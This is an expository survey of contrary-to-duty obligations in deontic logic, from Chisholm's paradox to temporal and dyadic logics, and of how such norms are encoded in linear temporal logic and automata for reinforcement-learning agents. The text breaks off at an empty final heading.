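# Contrary-to-duty obligations in linear temporal logic and reinforcement learning

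## Norms, traces and learning agents

A contrary-to-duty obligation is an obligation that comes into force when someone violates another obligation. For example, a library may require borrowers to return a book by the due date and to pay a fine if they don't. Returning the book is the primary obligation, and violating it triggers the duty to pay. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* finds such obligations wherever people talk about apology, compensation, punishment or damage control. They are needed because most people neglect a duty now and then, and it still matters what they do next. Logicians have found them hard to formalize since 1963, when Roderick Chisholm presented four ordinary sentences that sound consistent together but yield a contradiction in the standard logic of obligation.

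The difficulty has returned with reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Engineers who want to restrict what such an agent does often write the restriction in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for describing how a single course of events unfolds. This raises the question of whether a temporal formula can still specify what the agent should do after it has broken a rule. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, doubted that LTL was suitable for norms at all. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replied that LTL can represent many norms, but counted contrary-to-duty obligations among the hard cases.

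*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) identifies several contrary-to-duty obligations in the European Union's AI Act. One concerns notified bodies, the organisations that check whether AI systems conform to the rules. These bodies have a list of primary obligations, and violating them triggers a further obligation.

### Norms and constraints

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. Its basic operator is O, where O(p) means that p is obligatory. A prohibition on p is an obligation that p be false, O(¬p). Permission can be weak or strong. A weak permission is the absence of a prohibition, ¬O(¬p), whereas a strong permission is an exception to a prohibition that would otherwise apply. For example, a forester might forbid visitors to take wood but let anyone who has none take one piece.

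Most norms are conditional. The formula O(p | q) means "when q is true, p is obligatory". If q is in fact true, then O(p) follows, which logicians call factual detachment. An agent cannot violate a permission, but it violates O(p | q) at any moment when q is true and p is false.

Unlike the other restrictions an engineer might write down, a norm still holds after it is broken. Suppose a machine's specification states that its door is never open while the motor runs. If the door opens with the motor running, the statement is false and the specification no longer describes the machine. A rule against opening the door would still apply, and someone would have broken it. According to Governatori, breaking an obligation creates an illegal situation but no contradiction in the system that contains the obligation. Contrary-to-duty obligations depend on this feature because they apply only in situations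 that the primary obligation forbids.

### Linear temporal logic

Neufeld and colleagues test their ideas in a small computer game. A merchant crosses a forest, gathers wood and ore, and sells them at a market on the far side. Bandits attack in certain cells, and the merchant can end an attack by unloading all its goods for them to take. The atomic proposition d means that the merchant is in danger, and u means that it unloads.

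A trace is the sequence of states and actions an agent produces, described by which basic statements are true at each step. The trace {d}, {u}, { } has danger at step one, unloading at step two and neither at step three. LTL adds temporal operators to the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then):

- X φ, "next φ", is true at a step if φ is true at the following step. On the trace just given, X u is true at step one.
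- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", is true if ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that. At step one d U u is true: the danger lasts until the merchant unloads.
- F φ, "eventually φ", is true if φ is true now or at some later step. F u is true at steps one and two and false at step three.
- G φ, "always φ", is true if φ is true now and at every later step. G ¬d is false at step one and true from step two onwards.

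Only X and U are needed as basic temporal operators, because F and G can be defined using U. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, since φ always holds exactly when ¬φ never does. The operators can be nested. For example, G(d → F u) requires that whenever there is danger (d), unloading (u) happens at that step or later. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step. Each formula therefore divides traces into those that satisfy it and those that violate it, with no degrees of satisfaction or violation.

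LTL dates back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli and assumes infinite traces, but games and training episodes end. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi studied the same formulas on finite traces, an interpretation called LTLf. Most of the definitions carry over, with "every later step" now meaning every later step up to the end of the trace. At the last step, X φ is false for every φ because there is no next step. X u and X ¬u are therefore both false there, which cannot happen on an infinite trace. LTLf also has a weaker operator, N φ, which is true if φ holds at the next step or if there is no next step.

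Some formulas have a different meaning on finite traces than on infinite ones. On an infinite trace, G F u requires the merchant to unload infinitely often. On a finite trace, it requires only that the merchant unload at the last step, because F u must still hold there. An agent on an infinite trace can also violate F u by putting off unloading forever, without reaching a step at which the failure is certain. On a finite trace, any failure to satisfy F u is certain by the last step.

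### From a formula to an automaton

Any LTLf formula can be translated into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state as it reads a trace. The automaton consists of an alphabet (here, the possible sets of true statements), a set of states, an initial state, a transition function that determines the next state from the current one and the set just read, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state after reading the whole trace, and it accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

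Take F(d ∧ X u): at some step the merchant is in danger, and it unloads at the step after. Three states suffice.

1. In the initial state, q0, the merchant was not in danger at the previous step. Reading a step with d leads to q1, and any other step leaves the automaton where it is.
2. In q1 the merchant was in danger a moment ago. Reading u leads to q2. Without u, another d keeps the automaton in q1, and a step with neither sends it back to q0.
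3. In q2, the accepting state, the pattern has occurred, and the automaton stays there for good.

The trace {d}, {u}, { } moves the automaton from q0 to q1 and then to q2, where it remains, so it accepts. On {d}, { }, {u}, it moves to q1, returns to q0 and stays there, so it rejects. State q1 stores only the one fact about the past that the formula depends on.

Full LTL requires automata that read infinite words. The usual method builds a nondeterministic automaton and then makes it deterministic, a step that Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026) describe in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* as notoriously hard in theory and in practice. Finite-word automata are easier to handle and can be minimized efficiently, but their size can still grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan write in *Combining MORL with Restraining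 Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* that this is seldom a problem for norms, because the growth is driven by the number and nesting of temporal operators, and formulas for norms tend to have few.

### How a learning agent sees its environment

The standard model of an agent's environment is the labelled Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a labelling function that lists which basic statements are true. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, attaches the labels to states. But unloading is something the merchant does, so no state by itself shows it. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan attach labels to pairs of a state and an action, so the labels can include u as well as d. "Markov" means that the next state and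 the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy picks an action for every state. Its value is the expected sum of the rewards the agent receives by following it, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29.

The agent starts out knowing neither the probabilities nor the rewards. In Q-learning, the method behind most of the work on norms described here, it keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action: the discounted reward to expect from doing a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every move from s to s′ it corrects the entry:

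Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience can shift the estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry for the next state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The value computed from this experience is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards it, to 2.35. Once the table settles, the agent takes the action with the highest entry for its current state.

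Norms affect this calculation only if someone adds them to it. The merchant earns reward for gathering goods and delivering them to market. In the version of the game that Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan use, it loses reward for unloading anywhere else, including when it hands its goods to bandits. The obvious remedy is to add a reward for good conduct or a penalty for bad conduct, and this is sufficient as long as a single step is enough to tell which has occurred.

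A single step often does not show what an agent ought to do. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) imagine a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party and must give each guest exactly one of each. The robot may stand before the same guest with the same glass on two occasions but need to act differently, because on one of them the guest has already had a drink. If the robot's state leaves out what each guest has received, its table has only one entry for both occasions, when it needs two. Obligations to repair a violation raise the same problem. In an example from *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full, and if the cabinet is not full, the agent ought to see to it that an order goes out at the next step. Whether an order is due now therefore depends on the state of the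 cabinet one step ago.

Reward of this kind depends on the trace so far, which breaks the Markov assumption, so plain Q-learning no longer applies. De Giacomo and colleagues pair each LTLf formula with a reward. To restore the assumption, they translate each formula into an automaton and run all the automata alongside the environment. A state of the extended decision process is a tuple (q1, …, qm, s), which contains the current state of each automaton and of the environment. When the agent acts, the environment moves as before and every automaton reads the new step. The agent collects a formula's reward whenever that formula's automaton is in an accepting state. The extended state includes everything relevant about the past, so Q-learning works again. An earlier theorem by Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi shows that each policy for the extended process has an equivalent policy for the original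 problem, and vice versa.

The drawback is that each added automaton can multiply the number of states. A forest of 100 cells with two three-state automata gives up to 900 combinations, and the agent has to learn about every one it can reach.

### Two norms and four traces

The merchant also provides a minimal useful example of a contrary-to-duty obligation. The version that Neufeld and colleagues call the Pacifist Merchant has two norms: it should keep away from dangerous areas, and if it is in one, it should negotiate with the bandits by giving up its goods.

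- Norm 1 is O(¬d): the merchant must not be in danger.
- Norm 2 is O(u | d): if the merchant is in danger, it must unload, and at that very step.

Norm 1 is the primary obligation, and norm 2 is the contrary-to-duty obligation because its condition, d, is a violation of norm 1. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) presents the same structure abstractly, with one obligation to do a and another to do b if a is not done. Four three-step traces are enough to compare ways of encoding the two norms.

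| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Violations of norm 1 | Violations of norm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Repaired | d, u | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| Unrepaired | d | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated | d, u | d, u | – | 2 | 0 |

Intuitively, the clean trace ranks above the repaired one, and the repaired trace ranks above both the unrepaired and the repeated one.

Clean belongs above repaired because unloading makes up for being in danger without making the danger acceptable. Governatori makes a similar point about law, where a violation that someone has compensated for can still count as legal but is less ideal than no violation. The same difference separates full compliance, where the agent violates no obligation, from weak compliance, where the agent obeys a contrary-to-duty obligation for every obligation it violates. Repaired belongs above unrepaired because otherwise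 norm 2 would give a merchant already in danger no reason to unload. Repaired also belongs above repeated because unloading once does not permit the merchant to go back into danger. A merchant that enters danger at every opportunity is not following norm 1 as intended, even if it unloads each time.

The ranking does not order the traces "unrepaired" and "repeated". Each contains two violations, and which is worse depends on how much weight danger gets compared with resisting the bandits. The norms do not specify these weights, so a designer who needs an answer has to supply them.

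## Chisholm's paradox, from 1963 to the 1990s

Chisholm published his puzzle in December 1963, in an article that took up only four pages of the journal *Analysis*, as Ostalé (2014) records. It concerns a man called Jones, whose neighbours need help:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them that he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them that he is coming.
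4. He does not go.

Sentence 1 states the primary obligation. Sentence 3 is the contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only if Jones violates sentence 1. The story is ordinary, since neighbours who wait for help that never comes may be worse off than those who know they must look elsewhere. In *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, Loewer and Belzer (1983) retell it with a woman who ought to visit her grandmother. They require that the four formulas translating the sentences into logic be consistent and that none follow from another, because the English sentences appear to have both properties.

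### The contradiction in standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds the operator O to propositional logic. Logicians usually explain it with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Some worlds are acceptable from the standpoint of the actual one, and O p is true if p is true in all the acceptable worlds. SDL includes every tautology of propositional logic, along with two axioms and a rule:

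- **K:** O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If an implication and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent.
- **D:** O p → ¬O ¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Necessitation:** if p is provable, then so is O p.

Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them". The most literal translation of the four sentences leads to a contradiction in a few lines.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
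|---|---|---|
| 1 | O g | Sentence 1 |
| 2 | O(g → t) | Sentence 2 |
| 3 | ¬g → O ¬t | Sentence 3 |
| 4 | ¬g | Sentence 4 |
| 5 | O g → O t | Line 2 and axiom K |
| 6 | O t | Lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O ¬t | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O ¬t | Line 6 and axiom D |

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other.

In line 2 of the translation, the operator O covers the whole conditional, but in line 3 it covers only the consequent. Changing the scope of O in either line, or in both, doesn't solve the problem. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, report what happens when students test all four combinations of scope in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs and can search for counterexamples.

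| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O ¬t | The set is inconsistent |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g → O t | ¬g → O ¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| g → O t | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both of these redundancies occur |

The redundancies come from the meaning of →. In propositional logic, a conditional with a false antecedent is true whatever its consequent. Since Jones does not go, g → O t is true, but so is "if Jones goes, he ought to burn the house down". Similarly, if he goes in every acceptable world, then ¬g → ¬t is true in all of them, and so is ¬g → t. A formula that follows merely from his duty to go can't be what someone means by telling Jones what to do if he stays at home.

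Giving up axiom D removes the formal contradiction, and some philosophers reject D anyway because they believe in genuine moral dilemmas. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that O t and O ¬t are still derivable without D. Together they imply O(t ∧ ¬t). Anything follows from a contradiction, so they also imply O r for every r, which means that Jones's staying at home makes everything both obligatory and forbidden.

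Another unwanted result, the pragmatic oddity, affects even the consistent translation in the third row of the table. O g and O ¬t imply O(g ∧ ¬t), so Jones ought to go and to turn up unannounced. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who breaks a promise ought both to keep it and to apologise for not keeping it. Similarly, if the second norm for the merchant in the forest were d → O u, a merchant in danger would be obliged both to be out of danger and to be unloading its goods for bandits.

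SDL divides worlds only into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Every world in which Jones stays at home is unacceptable, and SDL cannot rank those where he keeps quiet above those where he falsely says he is coming. Similarly, a trace either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it, which is why Chisholm's puzzle matters for the dispute over LTL.

### Duties and repairs that apply at the same moment

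Jones's obligations seem to change over time. While he can still go, he ought to go and to tell his neighbours. Once it is too late to go, he ought not to tell them. Loewer and Belzer resolve the paradox by giving obligations dates, and temporal deontic logics use this idea in several forms. But this solution requires an interval between the violation and the repair, which some examples lack.

Forrester's gentle murder puzzle of 1984 is the best known. Smith ought not to murder his victim, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Smith does commit the murder. Let m stand for "Smith murders" and n for "Smith murders gently". O n follows from m and m → O n. A gentle murder is a murder, so n → m holds in every world, and therefore O(n → m) holds. Axiom K then gives O m, so Smith ought to commit murder. This contradicts the first premise, O ¬m.

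The cottage rule, associated with *Contrary-to-duty obligations* (Prakken and Sergot, 1996), has the same form but involves no action. There must be no fence around a holiday cottage, but if there is a fence, it must be white. A white fence is a fence, so SDL derives an obligation to have a fence.

Prakken and Sergot observe that dating the obligations doesn't help here, because the violation of the primary obligation and the fulfilment of the contrary-to-duty obligation happen at the same time. If Smith murders gently, a single act does both. Prakken and Sergot also reject a remedy that treats the condition of an obligation as a state of affairs and its content as an act, because both are acts in the murder case and both are states in the cottage case.

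In the fence example, the primary obligation can remain in force alongside the secondary one because the owner can take the fence down, whereas a murder can't be undone. As long as the fence stands, the owner is obliged to have no fence and, given that there is one, to have a white one. The merchant's norms are also of this kind, since the danger and the unloading belong to the same step. Dates can still explain why Jones's duties change, but they don't resolve every contrary-to-duty case.

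### Conditional obligation and detachment

Georg Henrik von Wright traced the fault to the conditionals. He proposed a two-place, or dyadic, operator O(p | q) that isn't built from O and →. An ordinary obligation O(p) then becomes O(p | ⊤), where ⊤ is any statement that is always true.

David Lewis gave one account of what the operator means. Instead of dividing worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones, he ranked them from better to worse. O(p | q) is true if some world with both q and p ranks above every world with q but without p. More simply, p is true in all the best q-worlds. For Jones, one suitable ranking from best to worst is:

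1. He goes and tells his neighbours.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays at home without telling them anything.
4. He stays at home after telling them that he is coming.

He goes in the best world overall, so O(g) is true. He tells his neighbours in the best world where he goes, so O(t | g) is true, and he keeps quiet in the best world where he stays at home, so O(¬t | ¬g) is true. These can all be true while he is actually at home, so the set is consistent. Neither conditional is redundant, because swapping the last two worlds makes only O(¬t | ¬g) false, and swapping the top two makes only O(t | g) false.

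A ranking works just as well for the fence example. Having no fence is best, a white fence comes next, and a fence of another colour is worst. The obligation to have a white fence if there is a fence concerns only the best of the worlds with a fence, so it doesn't imply that there ought to be a fence. The merchant's individual steps also fall into three ranks: out of danger, in danger and unloading, and in danger and not unloading.

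The dyadic operator raises the question of what Jones ought to do unconditionally. Factual detachment derives O(p) from O(p | q) when q is true, while a rival rule, deontic detachment, derives it when q is obligatory. A logic that keeps axiom D can't have both rules without bringing back Chisholm's contradiction, because deontic detachment gives O(t) from O(g) and O(t | g), and factual detachment gives O(¬t) from ¬g and O(¬t | ¬g).

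Lewis's logic has deontic detachment. If p is true in the best q-worlds, and the best worlds overall are q-worlds, then p is true in the best worlds overall. This preserves ordinary planning, where an obligation to reach a goal brings with it the obligations that accompany that goal. But the logic gives poor advice once someone has violated a duty. Even when Jones is at home, it yields O(t), the obligation to tell his neighbours that he is coming, and never O(¬t). Loewer and Belzer therefore read Lewis's formulas as prima facie obligations, which give a reason for acting that further facts can defeat. In their view, the logic can't express what Jones actually ought to do.

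Azizah al-Hibri chose factual detachment instead. In her logic, if Jones stays home, he ought not to tell his neighbours anything, and a merchant in danger ought to unload. Loewer and Belzer object that in this logic Jones is never obliged to tell his neighbours, although he plausibly was while he could still go. Factual detachment also causes a problem for logics that rank worlds. In Lewis's logic, O(p | p) is always true, because the best p-worlds are p-worlds. Adding factual detachment would make every fact obligatory, so a forbidden fence would be required as soon as it stood. Al-Hibri's logic does not contain O(p | p).

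Other logicians kept the ordinary operator O and replaced →. Mott's *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) discusses using a stronger conditional and concludes that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can reach from this one, not on a perfect world. One version reads sentence 3 as "if Jones were not to go, he ought not to tell them". According to the encyclopedia, this approach keeps the sentences consistent and independent but still leads to the pragmatic oddity. The approach also allows factual detachment without restriction. Decew argued against this in 1981 that the condition has to be settled as well as true, so someone who is going to break a promise but could still keep it does not yet have a duty to apologise.

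In 1998 Bonevac proposed a conditional that holds only in normal circumstances and gives factual detachment priority when the two rules conflict. Jones then has an obligation to keep quiet and none to tell. The encyclopedia's objection is that this confuses violation with defeat. Breaking a promise doesn't cancel the obligation to keep it, so a logic should be able to express that the obligation still held when someone violated it.

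### Carmo and Jones's ideal and actual obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones (no relation to the Jones of the story) built the idea of a settled condition into their logic, which they first published in 1997 and revised in 2002. They distinguish two senses in which something can be fixed. It may be fixed given what people have decided to do, or it may be fixed whatever anyone decides. Each sense has its own version of factual detachment:

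- An actual obligation to bring about p follows from O(p | q) if q is fixed given people's decisions, and those decisions leave both p and ¬p open.
- An ideal obligation to bring about p follows from O(p | q) if q is fixed whatever anyone decides, and both p and ¬p are possible under some decision.

Suppose Jones has firmly decided to stay at home but has not decided whether to contact his neighbours. His decision fixes that he stays at home, so he has an actual obligation not to tell them he is coming. He could have decided to go, so he also has an ideal obligation to go and tell them. The two obligations don't contradict each other because they use different operators. The violation is still represented, since Jones ideally ought to go and does not.

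The approach does not depend on time, so it also covers the cottage example. An owner who has resolved to keep a fence has an actual obligation to make it white and an ideal obligation to have none. Carmo and Jones required a solution to work for timeless examples, give both conditionals the same logical form, represent the violation and avoid the pragmatic oddity. According to the encyclopedia, their logic meets these requirements. Jaap Hage, reviewing the 1997 version, thought it was hard to reconcile reasoning about the ideal with reasoning about what to do in the real world in one logic, unless separate parts of the logic handled each, as in theirs.

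The encyclopedia raises a serious objection to the role of decisions, though. If actual obligations are the ones that should guide action, then a person who decides to break a promise acquires an actual obligation to apologise, and the obligation to keep the promise becomes merely ideal. But as long as the person can still change their mind, they ought to keep the promise, because deciding to neglect a duty doesn't remove it. The encyclopedia also casts doubt on the idea that "ought" has two meanings here, since the obligations might differ only in when they are in force. This explanation by timing works for the promise but is harder to apply to the fence.

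### Errors in the axioms

The logic has technical problems as well. Carmo and Jones describe conditional obligation with a function ob. A context is a set of worlds that are still open, and ob assigns to each context the propositions that are obligatory in it. Three of their conditions on ob sound harmless:

- **5(b):** if two propositions are true in the same worlds of a context, then both are obligatory there or neither is.
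- **5(d):** if p is obligatory in a context, then in any wider context it is obligatory that either p is true or the narrower context does not obtain.
- **5(e):** an obligation survives when the context narrows, provided that it is still possible to meet it.

Kjos-Hanssen proves in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* (2020, first published in 2017) that these three conditions make arbitrary things obligatory after a violation. Let h be "Jones wears a hat", which is unrelated to whether he goes.

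1. With all worlds open, g is obligatory.
2. Narrow the context to the worlds where "g or ¬h" is true. Going is still possible, so by 5(e) it is still obligatory.
3. Widen the context to all worlds again. By 5(d), it is obligatory that Jones goes or that the narrower context does not obtain, which amounts to "g or h".
4. Narrow the context to the worlds where Jones stays at home. "g or h" is still possible there, so by 5(e) it is obligatory.
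5. In those worlds "g or h" is true exactly when h is, so by 5(b) h is obligatory.

One can prove that Jones ought to wear a hat because he failed to help his neighbours. The same proof with ¬h in place of h shows that he ought not to wear one. Kjos-Hanssen found an earlier version of the problem in a 1996 term paper, and Carmo and Jones answered it by weakening a different condition, 5(c), which lets two obligations combine into one. The later proof doesn't use 5(c), so weakening that condition doesn't block it.

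Kjos-Hanssen argues that 5(d) and 5(e) belong to different conceptions of obligation. Suppose a function picks out the ideal worlds in every context. If everything true in all those ideal worlds is obligatory, 5(d) can stay, but 5(e) has to be weakened to the principle that obligations carry over to a narrower context when some of the ideal worlds remain in it. If instead a proposition is obligatory only when, within the context, it is true in exactly the ideal worlds, 5(e) can stay and 5(d) is unreasonable. On Kjos-Hanssen's account, the choice of ideal worlds in each settled context also generates a ranking of worlds. Prakken and Sergot had considered such a ranking essential for contrary-to-duty obligations, whereas Carmo and Jones thought it mattered which facts were settled.

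The axioms of Carmo and Jones's logic were still under dispute when *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) translated the logic into higher-order logic and supplied its first theorem prover, in Isabelle/HOL. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) used it alongside SDL and a ranking-based logic to check explanations that language models wrote for ethical and everyday conclusions. GPT-4o with SDL did best, producing valid explanations for 77.67% of the 103 examples. Carmo and Jones's logic had the shortest average solving time, but it and the ranking-based logic were more prone to malformed formulas. The examples mostly involve conflicting reasons, default assumptions and words such as "must", so SDL's success is little evidence of how well it handles violated duties.

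Carmo and Jones published another revision in *Carmo and Jones' logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised* (2022). *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) examines both this version and the original, with every mathematical claim verified in the proof assistant Lean. With finitely many worlds, the strongest 1997 version has only three kinds of model: those where nothing is obligatory, those where the only obligations are trivial ones that no available world violates, and those with exactly one forbidden world, where the only real obligation is to avoid it. In the last kind, an obligation that holds with all worlds open can be violated in only one world. Chisholm's story needs at least two such worlds, because Jones must be able to stay at home with or without telling his neighbours that he is coming. The system therefore has no model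 for Chisholm's story, which it was designed to handle.

The 2022 revision has a less drastic fault, which Kjos-Hanssen illustrates with exam grades. Suppose that a student whose grade will be A or B ought to get an A, and that one whose grade will be C or D ought to get a C. By 5(b), "A or C" is obligatory in both contexts, since in each it picks out the same grade as the original obligation. By a further condition, 5(f), an obligation that holds in two contexts also holds in their union, so "A or C" is obligatory when the grade could be anything from A to D. If an A is then ruled out, "A or C" is still possible, so by 5(e) it remains obligatory. Only a C can now satisfy it, so the student ought to get a C even though a B is available.

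A ranking of the grades would favor the B. "A or C" was obligatory in the wider context only because an A was the best result, and that reason no longer applies when an A is impossible. Condition 5(e) doesn't account for this change because it requires only that the obligation can still be met. Kjos-Hanssen's weaker condition would block the derivation here, since none of the ideal outcomes remains in the narrower context.

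## Obligations placed in time: temporal deontic logics since 1981

Carmo and Jones made obligations depend on which worlds are still open. In temporal deontic logics, worlds are ruled out as time passes. On Monday, Jones can still visit his neighbours that Friday. If he stays at home instead, every world in which he visited them has been ruled out by Saturday, and what he ought to do may have changed.

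### Moments and histories

An LTL formula describes a single trace. A logic of obligation needs more than one, since what an agent ought to do may differ from what it does. Temporal deontic logics therefore use a set of histories, each a complete course of events, which share a past and then branch. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, give a recent version. They evaluate a formula at a pair (h, t), which is a step t on a history h. The operators X and U look along h, as in LTL, and two further operators look sideways:

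- □φ, "it is settled that φ", is true if φ is true at t on every history that matches h up to that step.
- Oφ is true if φ is true at t on every acceptable history among these.

Suppose the merchant in the forest never unloads on its actual history. Then F u is false at the start, but the obligation O(F u) is still true there if the merchant unloads on every acceptable history.

The acceptable histories at each step come from the histories still open at that step. Rong and Ding also require that every agent always have at least one acceptable action. However badly an agent has behaved, it still has something it ought to do next, which leaves room for a contrary-to-duty obligation.

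These logics grew out of a long discussion about the times associated with obligations. According to *Temporal Aspects of Obligations in Deontic Logic*, which covers 1951 to 1981, Patricia Greenspan tried to solve Chisholm's paradox by considering when an obligation holds. Héctor-Neri Castañeda distinguished the time when an obligation holds from the time of the required action and the time when someone states the obligation. Richmond Thomason then argued in *Deontic Logic as Founded on Tense Logic* (1981) that deontic logic should be built on tense logic. Job van Eck developed a system in which both possibility and obligation are relative to time.

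### A promise with three dates

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of Chisholm's set with a date for each event. On Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and you will see her on Saturday in any case. You ought to keep the promise. If you keep it, you ought not to apologise on Saturday, and if you break it, you ought to apologise then. In fact, you break the promise.

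| | On Monday | On Friday, once you have broken the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the promise | Obligatory | No longer possible |
| Apologising on Saturday | Forbidden | Obligatory |

On Monday you can still keep the promise, and you keep it in every acceptable history. You have nothing to apologise for in those histories, so you ought not to apologise on Saturday. By Friday evening you have broken the promise in every history that remains, and you apologise on Saturday in the acceptable ones, so you now ought to apologise. The two obligations concern the same Saturday but hold at different times, so they don't contradict each other. The pragmatic oddity doesn't arise either, because at neither time are you obliged both to keep the promise and to apologise for breaking it.

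Van Eck described a dilemma about detachment. A conditional obligation seems pointless if it can never lead to an unconditional one. But if it always leads to one when its condition is true, harmless pairs of conditional obligations conflict whenever both conditions are true. Temporal logics avoid the dilemma with a restriction like Decew's, allowing detachment only when the condition is settled or doesn't concern the future.

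The obligation to apologise if you break the promise holds on Monday, but the logic does not guarantee that it still holds on Friday. The encyclopedia adds a further premise, independent of the original one, stating that it does. A temporal deontic logic can represent a lasting norm, but whoever formalises the norm must specify how long it lasts.

### Repairs before, during and after the violation

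*The Temporal Analysis of Chisholm's Paradox* (van der Torre and Tan, 1998) extended this approach with a logic that combines time with preferences. Whether preferences are needed depends on when the repair is due.

If the repair comes after the violation, as with the apology, placing the obligations in time resolves the paradox. By the time the agent has to act, the violation is settled and the obligation to repair it has replaced the original obligation.

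In Chisholm's own story, Jones would normally tell his neighbours he is coming before he sets out, so the repair (not telling them) comes before the violation (not going). Suppose he has to tell them on Thursday and go on Friday. On Thursday he can still go, so he ought to tell them. By Friday evening it is settled that he has not gone, but it is too late to keep quiet on Thursday. The formulas are consistent, but the obligation to keep quiet would take effect only if something settled the matter early, such as a flood that closed the road on Wednesday. If Jones just has no intention of going, the logic still requires him to announce a visit he won't make.

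Adding time to the logic does not help when the violation and the repair happen together, as in the fence and murder cases. The logic that handles the promise treats present facts as settled, so if the merchant is in danger now, it is in danger on every history still open, including the acceptable ones. O(¬d) is therefore false at the moment the merchant violates it. Ranking histories, as Lewis ranks worlds, avoids this difficulty.

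*Temporal deontic logic for the generalised chisholm set of contrary to duty* (Gabbay, 2012) covers chains of contrary-to-duty obligations in which each act may come before or after the one it depends on. Gabbay's logic adds a "yesterday" operator to the obligation operator O, so that a formula can refer to an earlier failure.

### Anderson's violation atom

Alan Ross Anderson proposed a different treatment of obligation in 1958. He added an atomic proposition V, "a violation has occurred", and defined obligation in terms of it:

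O p = □(¬p → V)

Anderson defined p as obligatory if, necessarily, a violation (V) occurs whenever p is false. He also assumed that V is avoidable, meaning that it is false in at least one possible world. This yields axiom D, which rules out p and ¬p both being obligatory, since V would then be true in every possible world. The definition reproduces standard deontic logic, so it does not solve Chisholm's paradox by itself.

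A single violation atom is also too coarse for the merchant example. If danger always implies V, then danger without unloading also implies V, so norm 2 follows from norm 1 and is redundant. Some translations of Chisholm's sentences had the same problem.

The remedy is to give each norm its own atom and use LTL to specify when the atom is true:

- G(v₁ ↔ d): norm 1 is violated exactly when the merchant is in danger.
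- G(v₂ ↔ (d ∧ ¬u)): norm 2 is violated exactly when the merchant is in danger and does not unload.

The four traces then receive these labels:

| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | – | – |
| Repaired | v₁ | – | – |
| Unrepaired | v₁, v₂ | – | – |
| Repeated | v₁ | v₁ | – |

These formulas cannot contradict each other, because for any sequence of dangers and unloadings there is exactly one way to assign the violation atoms. Breaking a norm makes a violation atom true, and the formula stays true. The method works in whatever order violation and repair occur. For Jones, one atom could stand for staying at home, another for going unannounced, and a third for staying at home after announcing a visit. If he stays at home without announcing a visit, only the first is true.

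The formulas are consistent, but they no longer contain any obligations. In LTL, v₁ is an atom like any other. The logic doesn't imply that v₁ is bad, that the merchant should avoid it, or that a trace with v₁ alone is better than one with both atoms. The designer has to decide what counts as a violation and rank the traces separately, for example by attaching a numerical penalty to each atom, as later work on learning agents does.

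Other logics build Anderson's idea into an obligation operator. In Paul Bartha's 1993 system, an agent is obliged to see to something if it is settled that there is wrongdoing unless the agent does so. The encyclopedia translates the promise example into this system and reports that the result is consistent. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum apply deontic logic to information systems, where a designer may want "soft" constraints that ideally hold but can be broken. For instance, a library database must be able to record that a book is overdue.

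### What remains after a missed deadline

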